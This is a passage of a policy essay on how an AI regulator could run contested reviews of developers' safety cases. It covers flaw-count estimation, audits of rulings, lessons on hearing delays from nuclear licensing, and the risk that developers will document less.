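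Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its ten must be half the total, so there are about 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), leaving an estimated four undiscovered. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same method, known as the Lincoln Index, for estimating how many security weaknesses remain in software. According to the paper, the estimate may be of little use if programmers are changing the code quickly. Both teams should therefore examine the same frozen version of an AI system.

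The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. With an overlap of five, it would be 24, and with seven, about 17.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes one team's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. Suppose the safety case has 40 flaws, but both teams have trained in the same methods, which can reveal only 20 of them. One team could find 12 flaws and the other ten, with six in common, making 16 in all. The method would estimate a total of 20 flaws, implying that four were left to find when there were actually 24.

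Two teams that rely on the same AI model could produce an even worse estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60 of Litvak's 100 errors, and rerunning the general-purpose models found no new ones. Two such runs would produce almost identical lists, so a regulator that treated them as separate teams would estimate that there were about 60 errors in total and none left to find, when the model had missed 40.

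Using different models helps, but only up to a point. Together, the eleven systems in Litvak's results missed seven of the 100 errors, whereas they would have missed practically none if each system's misses had been independent of the others'.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team examines mostly biology and the other mostly monitoring, they will find few of the same flaws even if together they have found nearly all of them. The regulator should therefore give both teams the same part of the safety case, choose teams that have different training and use different AI models, and treat the result as a minimum. The budget for a full contest already includes $600,000 for a second team, which could review one branch of the argument for this comparison.

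### Checking rulings afterwards

Once a system is in use, the regulator can compare the ruling with what happens, but serious incidents are too rare for this check to be enough. If 6% of approved systems went on to cause one, 50 approvals in a row would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. Such a record is therefore weak evidence that the panel is keeping the risk below 1%. The regulator also can't learn from incidents whether a blocked system was safe, because nobody used it.

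*After Cheap Discovery* (2026), a paper on software security, defines two measures that suit adversarial review. Remediation coverage is the share of known flaws that the developer has fixed. The escape rate is the share of all discovered flaws that were first found after release. If the review finds 16 flaws and the developer fixes 12, coverage is 75%. If users then find another four after release, the escape rate is 20%. But the escape rate also falls if nobody looks for flaws after release, so the regulator should record how much testing outsiders did.

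Reopening closed cases would catch mistakes that have not yet caused harm. *Randomly auditing research labs* simulates a similar policy for science, and cites a project that compared 67 trials published in leading medical journals with their original plans. In 58 of them, the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones. An AI regulator could likewise check whether the safeguards in use match those in the approved safety case.

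With 18 contests a year, the regulator might reopen three at random, including some that ended in a block. A new challenger and a new panel would get the original filing, but not the first risk case or ruling. If they often reach a different result, the outcome of a case depends too heavily on who handles it.

The regulator should also track what developers change, and when. It can compare early drafts of a safety case with the filed version, the filed version with the one that reached the hearing, and the conditions in the ruling with what the developer did six months later. A developer may add a safeguard a week before filing partly because of the challenger, even if the challenger never mentions it. But the developer may also have planned it all along, so this evidence will usually be suggestive at best.

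### How long hearings take

Developers' most serious practical objection will be delay, and experience in nuclear licensing partly supports it. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff figures reported in Nuclear News' *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines* (2026), the stage for hearing requests and objections took about five and a half months, a gap of a year or more often followed, and the model timetable then allowed nine months for the hearing itself. That adds up to more than two years. The Commission's proposed rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), adds that the hearing stage has on average taken substantially longer than nine months.

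Much of this time did not delay a licence, however, because the agency's staff were still reviewing the application. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025) attributes the slow licensing of new reactors at two American plants, Vogtle and V.C. Summer, mainly to delays in certifying the reactor's design. Many cases also end before an evidentiary hearing. The commission granted 60% of hearing requests over the past 20 years, and expects about a third of cases with a request to reach that stage.

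The avoidable delay came from holding the staff review and the hearing in sequence. According to Idaho National Laboratory, preparation for the hearing typically waited until the staff had finished the relevant part of their review, and a decision could then take another year or more. A new rule, published on 3 November 2026, requires hearings to start as soon as practicable after the agency admits an objection. The agency expects most cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest under six, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The agency's general counsel predicts in The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) that hearings will finish no later than the staff's review. The rule covers only proceedings announced from 3 December, so no completed case has tested these predictions.

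The AI timetable has a similar overlap, because the challenger starts work on a near-final version before the developer files. An eight-week contest would still be far faster than the nuclear hearings. Even the commission's streamlined hearing for the Hermes 2 test reactor, which relied on written documents and had no opponent, took ten weeks. The regulator should publish how long each contest takes.

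The cost of a hearing is easier to defend. The commission estimates that an applicant spends 3,925 hours on a contested case and an opponent about half that, or roughly $1.8 million and $0.6 million at its hourly rates. It had no data on what either side spends, so these figures are guesses. But a frontier developer would probably lose much more from a few weeks' delay than from fees on that scale.

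### Obstruction and empty ritual

Opponents can also use procedure to stall. According to the commission's proposed rule, parties frequently file new or amended objections throughout a case. The proposal was meant to stop them from delaying some licences simply by filing one. Late objections already needed good cause, and under the proposal a late objection would not count as pending until the presiding officer had found good cause. An AI regulator should adopt the same rule. It should also watch for obstruction by developers, who may prefer a long fight over documents to a hearing they expect to lose.

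The opposite failure is holding a hearing that nobody needs. American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold a hearing on certain reactor applications even when nobody objects. Only the applicant and the agency's staff take part, and the staff present evaluations they finished months earlier, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Idaho National Laboratory found that the hearings held between 2009 and 2023 took four to seven months, and that none reached a different conclusion from the staff.

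That record makes the review look like a ritual, though the staff may have worked more carefully because they knew a hearing was coming. Nobody can tell whether the review works without planting flaws and checking whether it finds them. An opponent should help a contested review find flaws, but a challenger who expects to lose every time may stop trying.

Rules can also be too narrow to have much effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says this appears to have happened with a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but did not meaningfully change what employers did. Contests could similarly keep focusing on one familiar danger and miss a worse one, so the regulator should compare the contests' subjects each year with reported incidents and near misses.

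### Will developers publish less?

Developers may write less down if they know an opponent will attack it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI safety cases, but the incentive exists. *After Cheap Discovery* points out that a flaw leaves a product equally exposed whether or not the company knows about it, but the company's legal position changes if it records the flaw and releases the product anyway. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers not to look for flaws.

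This matters less for legally required documents, because the regulator can return an incomplete filing and the challenger can read internal records. The regulator should also be more lenient about a flaw the developer disclosed than about one the challenger had to find.

Voluntary research is harder to protect. Google DeepMind chose to publish its scheming safety case, and outsiders learned a lot by criticising it. If a challenger could quote such a paper as an admission in a later contest, a company might keep the next one private. A statute could bar that use for, say, two years after publication, while still letting the challenger investigate the same weakness independently. Companies would still have some reason to withhold research, so contested review may make them somewhat less open.

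### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers catch false statements in practice cases but miss deletions | They rely too much on the developer's account | Allow more time for the sealed threat analysis |
| Two teams produce nearly identical lists | Shared training, methods or AI model | Replace one team or its model, and treat the estimate as a minimum |
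| Judges dismiss planted flaws that the challenger explained correctly | The panel lacks expertise | Add a specialist and retest |
| Known flaws remain open months after a ruling | Nobody is enforcing the conditions | Set a deadline for each fix, with limits on use if the developer misses it |
| Contests regularly overrun | Late documents or late objections | Pause the clock only for documents the developer owes, and screen late objections first |
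| Rulings never differ from what the regulator's staff expected | Possibly a ritual | Plant flaws in real filings and reopen more cases |
| Filings become shorter and vaguer | Developers are avoiding a written record | Return incomplete filings and give credit for disclosed flaws |
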